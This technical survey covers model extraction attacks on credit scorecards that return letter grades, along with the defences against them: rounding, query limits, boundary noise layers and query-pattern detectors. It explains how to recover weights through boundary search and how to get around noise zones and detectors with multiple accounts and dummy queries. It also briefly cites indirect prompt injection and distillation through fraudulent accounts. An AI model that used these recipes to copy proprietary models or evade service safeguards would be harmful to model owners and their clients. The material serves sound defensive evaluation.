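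The spammer wants the weights to find the easiest change that will work. Lowd and Meek show that if the effort each change takes is proportional to its size, the easiest way past a linear filter is to change only the feature that has the most effect for the effort. A broker who wants to get a client over the next cut-off has the same problem. The applicant with 500 points can get a C by cutting her utilisation to 33% or by waiting five years. If paying down the card is easier, she should do only that.

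### Retraining and active learning

Tramèr and colleagues tested the algorithm on yes-or-no logistic regression models with an average of 41 unknown numbers. It needed about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many as solving equations from exact probabilities, and 5,650 at most.

Another method, called adaptive retraining, starts with a batch of random inputs. The attacker trains a surrogate on the answers, then submits inputs near the surrogate's own boundary, where it is least certain. The attacker adds the new answers to the training data, retrains, and repeats this until the query budget runs out. With 827 queries on average, or about 20 per unknown number, the surrogate agreed with the original on over 99% of tested inputs. Retraining beat Lowd and Meek's boundary search when the budget was small, but boundary search was clearly better once there were enough queries to search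 along every feature. An attacker would choose retraining to reproduce the model's decisions and boundary search to recover its weights.

Models with more than two classes were much harder to extract. Lowd and Meek's algorithm doesn't apply to them, and retraining took 26,000 queries on average to reach 99.9% agreement. Those models had a separate set of weights for every class, which makes 20 unknown numbers with five classes and three characteristics. A scorecard with five grades has only one set of weights, and its grades come in a fixed order along a single score. An attacker who knows this should need closer to the number of queries that the yes-or-no models took.

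Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a general theory of these attacks that links them to active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, usually because labels are expensive. In one variant, query synthesis, the learner can make up its own examples. The researchers point out that any query synthesis algorithm is also an extraction attack, so progress on either also advances the other.

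The simplest example is a boundary on a line. Finding it to within a fraction ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples, but only log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. For a precision of one part in a thousand, that is about 1,000 random examples or ten chosen ones. A client who can submit only real applicants is close to the random case, because they would have to wait for applicants whose scores happen to be near a cut-off. An attacker who can invent applicants can submit ones near the cut-off without waiting.

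In experiments, an algorithm that chooses each query to shrink the set of remaining models as quickly as possible recovered a linear model with 64 features in 900 queries. The error was at most 0.0001, measured as the distance between the true and recovered weights after scaling both to the same length. On a smaller model trained on breast cancer data, the algorithm needed 400 queries, while Lowd and Meek's algorithm needed 970.

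*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that much of the success reported for extraction comes from data the attacker already has, not from querying, and that research on active learning finds much smaller savings for complex models. This objection applies to retraining, since a client with thousands of repayment records could train a decent model without any queries, but not to bisection on a scorecard, which uses no data except the answers.

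### Whole numbers, categories and ranges

If utilisation comes only in whole percentages, the attacker learns that C turns into D between 33% and 34%, and D into E between 66% and 67%. The boundaries are therefore 32 to 34 percentage points apart, so the weight is between 1.18 and 1.25. Repeating the search with other histories and missed payments moves the boundaries by fractions of a percentage point, which narrows the range, but never enough to tell 1.199 from 1.2.

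When the inputs are whole numbers, the answers for a few well-chosen inputs can determine all the others. *On the number of irreducible points in polyhedra* (2013) gives the example of the rule 5x + 9y ≤ 103, where x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 19. There are 400 possible inputs, but the answers for four of them, two just inside the boundary and two just outside, determine the other 396. Someone who knows the rule can pick out these four inputs at once, but an attacker has to search for them.

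An attacker can't bisect along a categorical characteristic, such as owning or renting a home, because there are no values between the categories. This is a minor obstacle as long as the scorecard also has a finely graded characteristic such as utilisation. The attacker sets the category, bisects along utilisation to find where the grade changes, and compares that point with the one for another category. A characteristic with four categories takes three extra bisections.

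Recovering the model is harder when every feature is coarse. Lowd and Meek prove that if all features are yes-or-no, even determining whether a given feature ever affects the outcome is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. A feature worth half a point matters only to an applicant whose other points fall just short of the threshold, and there may be only one such combination among millions. This result describes the worst case, and if the attacker already knows the other points and they add up to a few hundred at most, a computer can find the combination easily.

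The ranges in commercial scorecards also get in the way of bisection. Suppose that the owner of the running scorecard replaces −1.2u with these points:

| Utilisation | Points | Grade with ten years and no missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | −12 | C |
| 20 to 39 | −36 | C |
| 40 to 59 | −60 | D |
| 60 to 79 | −84 | E |
| 80 to 100 | −108 | E |

The grade now changes at 40% and 60%. These are edges of ranges, and nobody there has a score of exactly 520 or 480. An attacker who assumed a straight line would divide 40 points by 20 percentage points and get a weight of 2, which is far too high. The edges at 20% and 80% don't show up, because the drop in points there doesn't cross a cut-off. To see the edge at 20%, the attacker has to try a different applicant, such as one with five years of history, who falls from a C to a D there.

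The attacker can measure the points for a utilisation range by searching along history instead. Suppose the attacker already knows that each year of history adds 4 points, each missed payment deducts 15 and the constant is 520. In the lowest utilisation range, an applicant with no missed payments needs at least three years of history for a C, so the range deducts more than 8 points and at most 12. An applicant with three missed payments needs at least 15 years, so the range deducts more than 11 points and at most 15. If points are whole numbers, the answer is 12. Each search takes at most five queries, since history has only 31 possible values.

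If history also comes in ranges, the attacker has no finely adjustable input to measure with and must work out many unknown numbers together from inequalities, or fall back on retraining. Tramèr and colleagues report that Lowd and Meek's algorithm fails when the service converts categories into yes-or-no features, because the attacker can no longer vary those features freely. Adaptive retraining was about as accurate as before on the linear models they tested.

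### Interactions and boosted trees

All these searches rely on each characteristic having the same effect for everyone. In a model with interactions, a missed payment might lower the score by 15 points for someone with a long credit history and by 25 for someone with less than five years. An attacker who ran every search with a ten-year history would miss the difference, and the copy would give some newer borrowers too good a grade. A few test queries on different kinds of applicants would probably reveal the error.

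An attacker who can guess the form of the interaction can add it to the formula. Including the product of history and missed payments introduces one more weight, and each boundary point still gives one linear equation. Tramèr and colleagues describe an extension of Lowd and Meek's algorithm based on the same principle. However, the number of unknowns grows quickly if the attacker includes a product for every pair of characteristics. A scorecard with 12 numerical characteristics has 13 unknowns, and the products add another 66. At ten queries per unknown, the attacker needs about 790 queries instead of 130.

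Gradient-boosted trees, which many firms use for tabular data, are much more complex. Such a model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A model with 300 trees of eight leaves each has 2,400 leaf values, as well as the splits that lead to them. As utilisation rises, the score moves in many small steps and may sometimes go back up unless the owner prevents it. The grade can then change from C to D, back to C and to D again. Bisection would find one of these changes and miss the others.

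Copying even a single decision tree from labels alone takes many queries. On a tree that predicted income from census data, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 244,188 queries, compared with 18,323 for the path-finding attack, which relies on more detailed answers. Their copy predicted incomes correctly 80.2% of the time and the original 81.2%, but the two may have been wrong about different people. Tramèr and colleagues didn't test models that combine many trees, but suspected that attackers would get only a rough approximation. In a security application reviewed in *SoK* (2026), attacks using counterfactual explanations copied boosted trees better than attacks using predictions alone. An attacker who sees only grades would probably have to train a similar model on them and accept some mistakes.

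### Neural networks from labels alone

Neural networks have many more unknown numbers than scorecards, but cryptographers have found ways to recover some networks from labels. These networks are built from neurons, units whose output is zero until their input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Within any region where no neuron switches on or off, the network is linear, so the boundary between two labels is made of flat pieces. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by bisection and follows the boundary until it bends. A bend shows that a neuron has switched, and enough bends from the same neuron reveal its weights.

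Carlini and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model could be recovered from grades alone in polynomial time, but their argument had a gap. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, pointed out that a single neuron that is almost always switched on can block the attack, and that finding inputs where it switches gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They proposed recovering its weights from the next layer instead. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) removed a computational bottleneck, the step that groups the bends belonging to the same neuron, and made extraction several orders of magnitude faster.

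*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) presented the first complete attack on trained deep networks using only labels. The targets were small image classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random-noise inputs, but this doesn't directly measure agreement on real images. As with approve-or-decline answers, the labels left the scale of the network's internal scores unknown.

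The attack took about 5.3 billion queries on a network with four hidden layers and 106 billion on one with six. At a tenth of a second per query, roughly the speed Tramèr and colleagues measured on Amazon's service, 5.3 billion queries sent one after another would take almost 17 years. The attacker must also know the network's layout and be able to submit inputs with many decimal places, which isn't possible on a form that accepts only whole years and counts of missed payments.

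## Measured effects of rounding and banding

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to copy a credit model that returns letter grades. Researchers have tested related measures, such as rounding probabilities, replacing percentages with words and returning only a label. The results depend heavily on the attack, and a weak defence can look perfect when tested against an attack not adapted to the rounding.

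### Fewer decimal places

Tramèr and colleagues repeated their equation-solving attack on softmax regression models after rounding the probabilities the models returned. Softmax regression is a form of logistic regression that gives a probability for each of several classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. At two or three places, the copies made more mistakes, but still far fewer than copies trained on labels alone. Commercial services already rounded a little in 2016, when BigML reported five decimal places and Amazon 16 significant digits.

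A probability rounded to two decimal places still carries a lot of information. In the running scorecard example, a score of 500 means an 85% chance of repayment, and each extra point adds about 0.22 percentage points. Rounding to two decimal places, or a whole percentage, hides score differences of up to about 4.5 points. Near a score of 600, the chance of repayment rises more slowly, so the same rounding hides differences of up to about 20 points.

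| Answer | Points hidden near 500 | Points hidden near 600 | Effect on softmax models in tests by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability to four decimals | 0.05 | 0.2 | None |
| Probability to three decimals | 0.5 | 2 | Weaker attack |
| Probability to two decimals | 4.5 | 20 | Weaker attack |
| Letter grade | 40 | 40 | Not tested |

A grade is coarser than any rounding tested in that experiment, about nine times as coarse as a whole percentage near 500 points and twice as coarse near 600. It should therefore hinder equation solving more than the rounding did.

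Path-finding, the attack on decision trees, is more sensitive to rounding because it has to tell the leaves apart. If two leaves have confidence values of 0.8462 and 0.8457, rounding to three places turns both into 0.846, and the attacker can miss the split between them. Tramèr and colleagues reran the variant that submits queries with blank fields on public trees from BigML. Rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack on four of the six classification trees, including the one trained on German credit data. On the other two, rounding did not weaken the attack until it reached two places. One of those two trees had 318 leaves and 51 classes and the other had 109 leaves and two classes, so an owner could hardly have guessed from a tree's size whether rounding would protect it.

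Rounding the confidence values did not protect regression trees, which predict a number, because that number was different in every leaf. A tree that computes a credit score is a regression tree, so its owner would have to round the score itself, as banding does. Tramèr and colleagues mention rounding the predicted number but didn't test it, and they warn that it may harm honest users more than rounding confidence values. If a tree with 26 leaves, like the German credit one, returned only five grades, at least one grade would cover six or more leaves. Path-finding would probably miss much of such a tree, and the attacker would need another method.

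### Five words instead of a percentage

Google's service for recognising emotions in photographs of faces already returns something close to grades, rating emotions on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) imitated this scale on Amazon's service and Face++, which both return exact confidence values. They replaced each value with the midpoint of its interval, so that anything from 0.5 to just under 0.7 became 0.6. They then trained a neural network on these midpoints and compared its fidelity with that of a copy trained on the exact values.

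| Set of photographs | Change in fidelity, Amazon (points) | Change in fidelity, Face++ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| KDEF | −1.54 | +0.43 |
| RAFDB | −2.76 | −0.76 |
| EXPW | −1.98 | +0.31 |
| FER+ | −0.45 | −0.98 |
| Average | −1.68 | −0.25 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that coarsening the scores weakens extraction somewhat but is not a sufficient defence. Their attacker didn't even make the best use of the intervals. Powell and Whitehouse's results on rounded measurements suggest that, at least for a linear model, treating an answer as a range can give a much more precise copy than treating it as a midpoint.

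The drop might be larger for a credit service. Amazon rates eight emotions, so each answer contained eight coarse values, whereas a credit service would return a single grade. The copies' fidelity also started at only 63% to 78% on the two services, so it had less room to fall. Fidelity here measures only whether the copy picks the same top emotion as the original, so a copy could get every confidence value slightly wrong without lowering its fidelity.

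### Attacks that ignore the rounding

Suppose the owner of the scorecard in the running example tests whether banding works by using the four-equation attack. The attack needs numbers, so the owner replaces each grade with the midpoint of its band. Applicants 1, 3 and 4 have a D, which becomes 500, and applicant 2 has a C, which becomes 540.

| Answers | Scores put into the equations | Recovered scorecard |
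|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 500, 540, 509, 486 | 520 − 1.2u + 4t − 15m |
| Scores rounded to the nearest ten | 500, 540, 510, 490 | 510 − u + 4t − 10m |
| Midpoints of grades | 500, 540, 500, 500 | 360 + 2u + 4t + 40m |

Rounding to the nearest ten gives a rough but sensible copy. The copy made from grades is absurd, because it adds 40 points for every missed payment. Boundary search still recovers the same scorecard from the same grades in about forty queries, so the bad copy does not show that banding prevents extraction.

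The four-equation attack failed because it treated a range as an exact number, which a real attacker who noticed the letter grades would not do. Security researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it with the defence in mind. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains why testers need adaptive attacks in a different setting, where the attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read. Ready-made attacks give a useful baseline, but a resourceful attacker who knows about the defence will look for its particular weaknesses, and testers who don't do the same will overestimate the protection.

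*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 MIT course report by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tests rounding against both kinds of attack on small neural networks that return a single number, as a credit model does. The existing attack changes an input very slightly and measures the tiny change in the output. It recovered eight of nine networks from full-precision outputs. It recovered none when the outputs were rounded to 32 bits, in steps of about 0.0000000005, although this changed them by only about one part in ten billion on average.

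An attacker can estimate the slope of a model's output despite rounding by taking large steps instead of tiny ones. This attack was designed because rounding had seemed to give complete protection with no drawback. As the input changes, a rounded output goes up or down like a staircase. The attacker moves the input a known distance, counts the stairs, multiplies by the height of a stair and divides by the distance to get the slope. The count can be off by about one stair, so a stretch of 64 stairs gives the slope to within about 1.5%. The stretch must not include a point where a neuron switches on or off, because the slope changes there.

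This attack succeeded in all six runs with outputs rounded to 20 bits or more, in five of six at 18 bits and in one of six at 16. It always failed at 14 bits or fewer, because the rounding steps were so large that the attacker could not cross enough of them before a neuron switched on or off. More queries didn't help. On a wider network, the attack used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits, but it failed at 16 bits even with 31.5 million.

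The standard for success was generous, since a copy counted as useful if its average error was less than half the average size of the output. But the limit of 16 to 18 bits applies to only one attack on networks with one hidden layer. In a single run on a network with two hidden layers, the attack still worked at 8 bits, with an average error of about 11%, and failed only at 4. Noman and colleagues nevertheless recommend 8 bits as safe. Ito and colleagues' attack recovered deeper networks from labels alone, which are coarser than any of these outputs, though it took billions of queries. Rounding may therefore make a network harder to copy without making copying impossible.

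Noman and colleagues' adapted attack would be much easier against a linear scorecard. A scorecard has no neurons, so its slope is the same everywhere and the attacker can measure it over an input's full range. Raising utilisation from 0% to 100% lowers the running score by 120 points. If the service rounds to the nearest ten, the difference between the two answers is off by at most ten points, so two queries give the weight on utilisation to within 0.1 of its true value. With grades, each step is 40 points and the attacker can observe only a few of them, so boundary search is the better method.

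Engineers also use the word "quantisation" for rounding the weights inside a network to save memory, which is different from rounding the scores it returns. Noman and colleagues found that the original attack worked almost perfectly on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 bits, because the outputs still changed smoothly. In *DivQAT*, Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu (2025) train image classifiers with rounded weights in a way that makes them harder to copy, but their results do not measure the effect of returning letter grades.

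A recent test on tabular data (rows of named characteristics, like those on a loan application) follows the same pattern. The Autolycus attack relied on ranges of values that some services include when they explain an answer. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a logistic regression that distinguishes 17 kinds of crop, with a limit of 1,000 queries. When the service withheld the ranges, Autolycus's fidelity fell from 80.4% to 39.5%. But the ranges came from simple statistics about the data, which an attacker with a few similar records could estimate. An attack that did this and also searched for boundaries reached 91.6%.

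However, on data sets with only categorical features, the new attack did slightly worse on average than Autolycus did with the ranges available. All these attackers also saw probabilities, so the experiment doesn't measure what grades would hide. It does suggest that a model's owner should check whether an attacker could get the missing information elsewhere. For example, a client with repayment records can use them to work out a scorecard's scale.

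An owner can also estimate the most that a defence could achieve. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) considers a service that distorts its probabilities but keeps the most likely label correct. An attacker can always ignore the probabilities and use the labels, so the best attack is never weaker than a label-only attack. Grades must also be correct to be useful to lenders, so an attacker who can invent applicants can still use boundary search.

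### How much labels hide

If an attacker can fall back on labels, hiding the probabilities can gain the defender at most the difference between what an attack achieves with probabilities and with labels. That difference varies widely. On logistic regression, searching for the decision boundary using labels took about 50 times as many queries as solving equations using exact probabilities. But in tests on image classifiers, *PRADA* (2018) found that using probabilities instead of labels raised the copy's agreement with the original by only 0 to 3 percentage points, and noted the contrast with simpler models.

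Other experiments on neural networks found small differences. *ES Attack* (2020) tested services that gave a probability only for the most likely class of an image. This restriction reduced the copies' best accuracy by 2.86% on average and made a real difference on only one data set. In the main setting of *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, copies trained on full probabilities were not significantly better than copies trained on the model's labels, or even on the true answers. Access to the model helped attackers mainly when they knew little about the kind of data it was meant for.

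This is probably because of how the attacks work. Exact probabilities let an attacker solve for a linear model's few unknown numbers, but someone copying an image classifier usually trains a new network to imitate it rather than trying to recover its weights. Correct labels for enough suitable images provide most of what that training needs. Small losses for the attacker in image experiments therefore don't mean that grades hide little from someone attacking a scorecard.

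These measurements may be a better guide to how banding affects a client that has years of repayment records, because the service's scores or grades add little to that client's own data. A competitor without data depends much more on the service's answers, so banding should hinder it more.

Returning only labels seems to hide more of a decision tree. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) reran the path-finding attack on ten trees they had trained with BigML, this time using predictions without confidence values. Copies of the eight classification trees agreed with the originals on 54% to 95% of cases. The lowest figure was for a tree with two classes, where random guessing would be right about half the time. Adding confidence values could improve the attack significantly.

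The two regression trees returned numbers. The attack copied one of them perfectly with 28,088 queries but did not finish copying the other, which had 235 leaves, within the researchers' one-hour limit.

The poor results on classification trees also come partly from using the wrong attack, since path-finding can't tell the leaves apart when a tree returns only two labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' label-only method produced a copy of a census tree that was almost as accurate as the original, but it needed a large number of queries. Returning only labels does seem to protect trees, though less completely than Sander and colleagues' tests alone suggest.

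### From these tests to credit grades

Khouna and colleagues ran extraction attacks on decision trees and forests trained on the German credit data and on a set of 29,623 credit card records. The models gave yes-or-no answers, and the attacker also received counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. A test of credit grades could use the same data with little extra work.

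For a scorecard, such a test would probably give the same result as the label-only experiments. An attacker can turn five grades into two labels by treating A, B and C as "yes" and D and E as "no". Any attack that copies a linear model from yes-or-no answers therefore also works on grades, which give the attacker three more cut-offs to use. An attacker who can submit invented applicants with finely adjustable values should be able to copy a graded scorecard in at most a few thousand queries, even if it has dozens of characteristics.

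Much less is known about boosted trees, because none of the rounding experiments covered them. The experiments on single trees suggest that coarse answers would hide many of the splits, but the failure of path-finding is weak evidence of how well an attacker could do by training a similar model on the grades.

Most of these attackers could also make up their own inputs. The basic attack by Liang and colleagues instead used photographs from existing collections, so it is the closest to a client who can submit only real applicants. Coarse answers barely hindered this attack, but the attacker could submit up to about 27,000 photographs, whereas a small lender might see only a few hundred applicants a year.

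Fidelity on grades, the usual measure of success, does not measure how well the copy orders applicants within a grade. That order matters to a competitor selling a rival score, so a useful experiment would also report how often the copy correctly picks the safer of two applicants with the same grade.

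## Query limits, noise and detection alongside grades

An attacker needs four exact scores to copy the example scorecard, or about forty grades. How much the extra queries hinder the attacker depends on what each query costs and whether the service accepts made-up applicants. An owner who wants more protection can also add noise to the answers or look for clients who send suspicious queries.

### What the extra queries cost

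Suppose the service charges $1 per query and allows each client 20 queries a day. The table compares the running scorecard with a linear model that has 50 characteristics and therefore 51 unknown numbers. Each boundary search takes ten queries. The last row uses the rate that Tramèr and colleagues measured for Lowd and Meek's algorithm, about 50 queries per unknown number.

| Attack | Running scorecard | Model with 50 characteristics |
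|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | $4, 1 day | $51, 3 days |
| Grades, published cut-offs | $40, 2 days | $510, 26 days |
| Grades, secret cut-offs | $60, 3 days | $530, 27 days |
| Grades, 50 queries per unknown | $200, 10 days | $2,550, 128 days |

Banding with published cut-offs makes the attack ten times as expensive, but extracting a model with 50 characteristics still costs only $510. At cloud prices the cost is negligible. Amazon charged $0.0001 per query, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues priced their 900-query extraction of a 64-feature model at nine cents.

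Raising the price per query deters a competitor, but not a client that wants to stop paying fees. A lender with 15 applicants per working day recovers the cost of 510 extra queries from the fees its copy saves in 34 working days, or about seven weeks. Raising the price to $10 multiplies both the cost of the attack and the fees saved by ten, so the lender still breaks even in the same time.

A daily limit works better if it is close to the number of queries the client needs. With 15 genuine applicants a day and a limit of 20, this lender has five spare queries a day, so copying the larger model takes 102 working days, though copying the three-characteristic scorecard still takes only eight.

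An attacker with 26 accounts could make all 510 queries in one day. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its language model Claude, an average of about 670 per account. A credit service that vets every client before opening an account should be much harder to attack this way.

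The owner can also delay the answers. An attacker can submit all the queries for exact scores at once, but each step of a bisection depends on the previous grade. If the service returns grades overnight, ten steps take ten nights, even if the attacker runs the searches for all the boundaries in parallel. The attacker can get the same precision in two nights by trying 31 evenly spaced values per boundary each night, but this takes 62 queries per boundary instead of ten.

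### Invented applicants and real files

These figures assume that the attacker can choose every input. That depends on how the service gets its data.

| Access | What the attacker controls | Likely attack on the running scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Open interface | Every field, including decimals | Boundary search, about 40 queries |
| Lender's portal | Typed figures, in whole numbers | Boundary search, about 28 queries, less precise |
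| Credit bureau | Only which real person to look up | A surrogate trained on hundreds or thousands of grades |

An attack through the portal needs fewer queries because seven are enough to search 101 whole percentages, but the attacker then learns the weight on utilisation only to within a few hundredths of a point. At a minute per form, the attack takes about half an hour. If the portal looks up card balances at a bureau instead of accepting typed figures, the attacker is in the same position as a bureau's client.

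Boundary search fails at a bureau because each step requires a particular applicant. After seeing a D at 37.5% utilisation, the attacker next needs an applicant with 31.25% utilisation, the same ten years of history and no missed payments, who may not exist. Real applicants usually differ in several ways at once. Suppose one has 31% utilisation and nine years of history and gets a D, while another has 36% and 12 years and gets a C. Neither has missed a payment. The attacker learns that three more years of history outweigh five more percentage points of utilisation, so a year is worth more than 1.67 points, while the true figure is 3.33.

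The client can still combine many such comparisons by training a surrogate, with one set of weights and four cut-offs, to reproduce the grades of past applicants as closely as possible. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite standard results for a yes-or-no linear model with d features. To reach an error rate of ε, a learner needs on the order of d/ε random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, but only about d log(1/ε) if it can choose which examples to have labelled and the data are suitably distributed. With 50 features and an error rate of 1%, that is roughly 5,000 random applicants or 330 chosen ones. The lender with 15 applicants a day would take 16 months to collect 5,000.

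A client with a large stock of old files can do better by having only the most informative ones graded. This approach, called pool-based sampling, is adaptive retraining with real files instead of invented applicants. It works only if the bureau will grade anyone the client names and the client already knows those people's details.

Querying with real applicants helps a client predict grades more than it helps find the weights. If people with missed payments also tend to have high utilisation, the client can't easily tell which of the two lowered their grades. The surrogate may then do well on typical applicants but badly on someone with six missed payments and an unused card.

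For complex models, however, real data can help the attacker. *PRADA* found in tests on image classifiers that copies needed some natural images to agree closely with the original, and that artificial images were less efficient for training. Accepting only real files is therefore a stronger defence for a scorecard than for a neural network, whose attackers would want real files anyway.

### Random answers near a cut-off

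If an open interface has to accept invented applicants, the owner can make boundary search less reliable by giving some wrong answers. Giving them at random to all applicants is wasteful. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels of the 64-feature model, the attack needed 36,546 queries instead of 900, but still cost only $3.65 at Amazon's prices. Honest users would have received wrong answers 40% of the time.

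In *BDPL*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) proposed adding noise only near the boundary, where an attacker searches. Their "boundary differentially private layer" sits between a yes-or-no model and its users and handles each query as follows.

1. If someone has submitted the same input before, return the same answer as last time.
2. Otherwise, compute the true answer, then move each feature up and down by a set distance Δ and check whether the answer changes.
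3. If it never changes, the input is far from the boundary, so return the true answer.
4. If it does change, the input is in the sensitive zone. Return the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise, and store the result.

The probability depends on a privacy setting ε:

p = ½ + √(e^(2ε) − 1) ÷ (2 + 2e^ε)

At ε = 0.01, the strictest setting that Zheng and colleagues tested, p is 53.5%, so the returned answer is little better than a coin toss. The guarantee limits what an attacker can learn about whether the true answers for any two inputs in the zone match. If the attacker initially thinks a match and a mismatch are equally likely, seeing the two returned answers moves those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, a change of about 1% at this setting.

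Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous and whether a person earns over $50,000. For inputs in the zone, the layer reduced the copy's agreement with the original by up to 12 percentage points. In three of the four tests, more than 80% of answers remained correct after 20,000 queries. In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) still obtained copies that agreed with protected models on over 80% of cases, but they averaged the answers to repeated queries. The stored answers in step 1 prevent this averaging.

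The layer handles only two classes, so an owner with five grades would have to apply it at each cut-off separately. With the Δ used in the main tests, the zone on the running scorecard would extend 7.5 points on either side of a cut-off. An applicant with ten years of history and no missed payments would always get a C at utilisation from about 6.3% to 27.1%, either a C or a D at random from 27.1% to 39.6%, and always a D just above that.

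Zheng and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot find the boundary within the zone, however many queries they make. But an attacker can find the edges of the zone instead and work out the cut-off, which is halfway between them, at 33.3%. To test whether a point is in the zone, the attacker submits ten applicants whose utilisation differs by hundredths of a percentage point. The layer treats them as different inputs, so it randomises each answer separately. If they are inside the zone, on its C side, the chance that all ten get a C is 0.2%. Finding both edges takes about 200 queries, compared with ten to find the cut-off without the layer, so copying the scorecard takes about 800 queries instead of 40. At $1 each, this raises the cost of copying from about $40 to about $800 but does not prevent it.

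This increase comes with wrong grades for some honest applicants. If scores are spread evenly within the middle grades, 15 points in every 40 are in a zone, and about 17% of people in those grades get the wrong one. The applicant with 500 points who reduces her utilisation from 50% to 33% now has 520.4 and deserves a C, but she has a 46% chance of getting a D, while someone with 515 points may get a C. If she gets a D, the lender cannot give her a truthful reason based on her finances. Because the service stores its answers, applying again with the same data gives the same wrong grade, though a trivial change in her balance might correct it.

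### Noise for suspicious accounts

Caliber (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *Caliber*, August 2026) is a defence for models that return a score for each of several possible answers. When a detector has flagged an account, the service adds random noise from a bell curve to every score it returns to that account. All other accounts get unaltered scores.

The same amount of noise can ruin one model and barely affect another, so Caliber measures noise relative to the model's own scale. This scale, S, is the median gap between the two highest scores across about 2,000 test inputs. The noise level is v = σ²/S², where σ² is the variance of the noise. A curve fitted to test results gives the noise needed for a chosen accuracy, such as 75% of the original. Across more than thirty combinations of models and data sets, the average error in reaching the target was 0.6% to 1.4%. A credit service that returns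 one score has no gap between top scores, so it would need another measure of scale, perhaps the distance to the nearest cut-off.

An attacker can submit the same input many times and average the answers. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on what this costs. To reduce the noise on one input from v to a usable level, v_use, the attacker needs at least

M ≥ v ÷ v_use

queries, whatever method they use to combine the answers. If a credit service added noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, reducing it to 5 points would take at least (20 ÷ 5)² = 16 queries for each applicant.

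In a test on images, a copy made from unaltered scores was 60.5% accurate. With noise set to keep 75% of the original model's accuracy, the copy's accuracy fell to 50.0%. Averaging four queries per image raised it to 56.9%, and averaging 16 raised it to 60.4%. When the noise depended only on the image, so that repeating a query gave the same answer, 16 queries per image left the copy at 50.3%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get around this by submitting near-duplicate images.

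They also stress that the bound applies to recovering the true scores for one input, not to extracting a whole model. This limitation matters a great deal for a scorecard, because an attacker can copy it without knowing anyone's true score. Fitting a line through the noisy scores of 1,000 different applicants averages out the noise. If utilisation is spread evenly from 0% to 100% and varies independently of the other characteristics, the fitted weight is typically within about 0.02 of the true 1.2, even with 20 points of noise on every score.

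That attack takes far more queries than the forty needed with correct grades, so noisy scores could protect the scorecard better than banding. But they would be much less useful, because a lender who sorted them into grades would give the wrong grade to about 39% of applicants in the middle grades.

Caliber can also add noise before the service picks a label, which is closer to what a graded credit service would need. In one test, this reduced the original model's accuracy to about 47% and the copy's from 60.5% to 44.9%. When the attacker used the most common of 64 answers per image, the copy's accuracy rose to 56.0%. Wang and colleagues point out that when a service returns only labels, this protection necessarily makes answers less accurate for legitimate users. They say Caliber makes extraction harder but does not prevent it, and recommend combining it with query limits. They tested it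 on image and language models, against attackers who used ordinary inputs similar to the training data.

A service can flag an account holder by mistake, and Wang and colleagues say that such users may need a way to appeal. In lending, the harm would also reach people who have no account. If a service wrongly flags a small lender, that lender's applicants get distorted scores because of queries they didn't make, and they may never find out.

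### Recognising an attack from its queries

Caliber needs a detector to decide which accounts to flag. *PRADA* presents an early one, which measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier query from the same client that received the same label. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary clients, but an attacker who moves inputs by chosen steps produces clusters of similar distances. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA applies a statistical test and raises an alarm if they are too far from a bell curve.

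On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms. It caught a third, which started with 5,000 random inputs, about 560 queries after the attacker began searching for boundaries. On a model that recognises traffic signs, one attack escaped unless the test was made stricter, and the stricter test raised many false alarms when a simulated car photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached. A broker who tries several card balances for one applicant might also look suspicious, because the queries would be so similar.

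Bisection should be easy to recognise because its steps halve each time, from 25 percentage points to 12.5, 6.25 and so on. But copying the running scorecard takes only about forty queries, so the attack would be over before PRADA started testing. Copying the model with 50 characteristics takes 510 queries, but six accounts could share the searches and stay below 100 queries each.

An attacker with one account can hide the pattern among dummy queries. *PRADA* estimates that this takes at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as attack queries, or $1,530 to $5,100 more for the larger model. A lender may be able to do it more cheaply, because it already pays to score real applicants and can mix invented ones in with them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that researchers usually test detectors on accounts that are either entirely honest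 or entirely devoted to extraction. Its detector instead compares all the traffic in a period, possibly from many users, with normal traffic.

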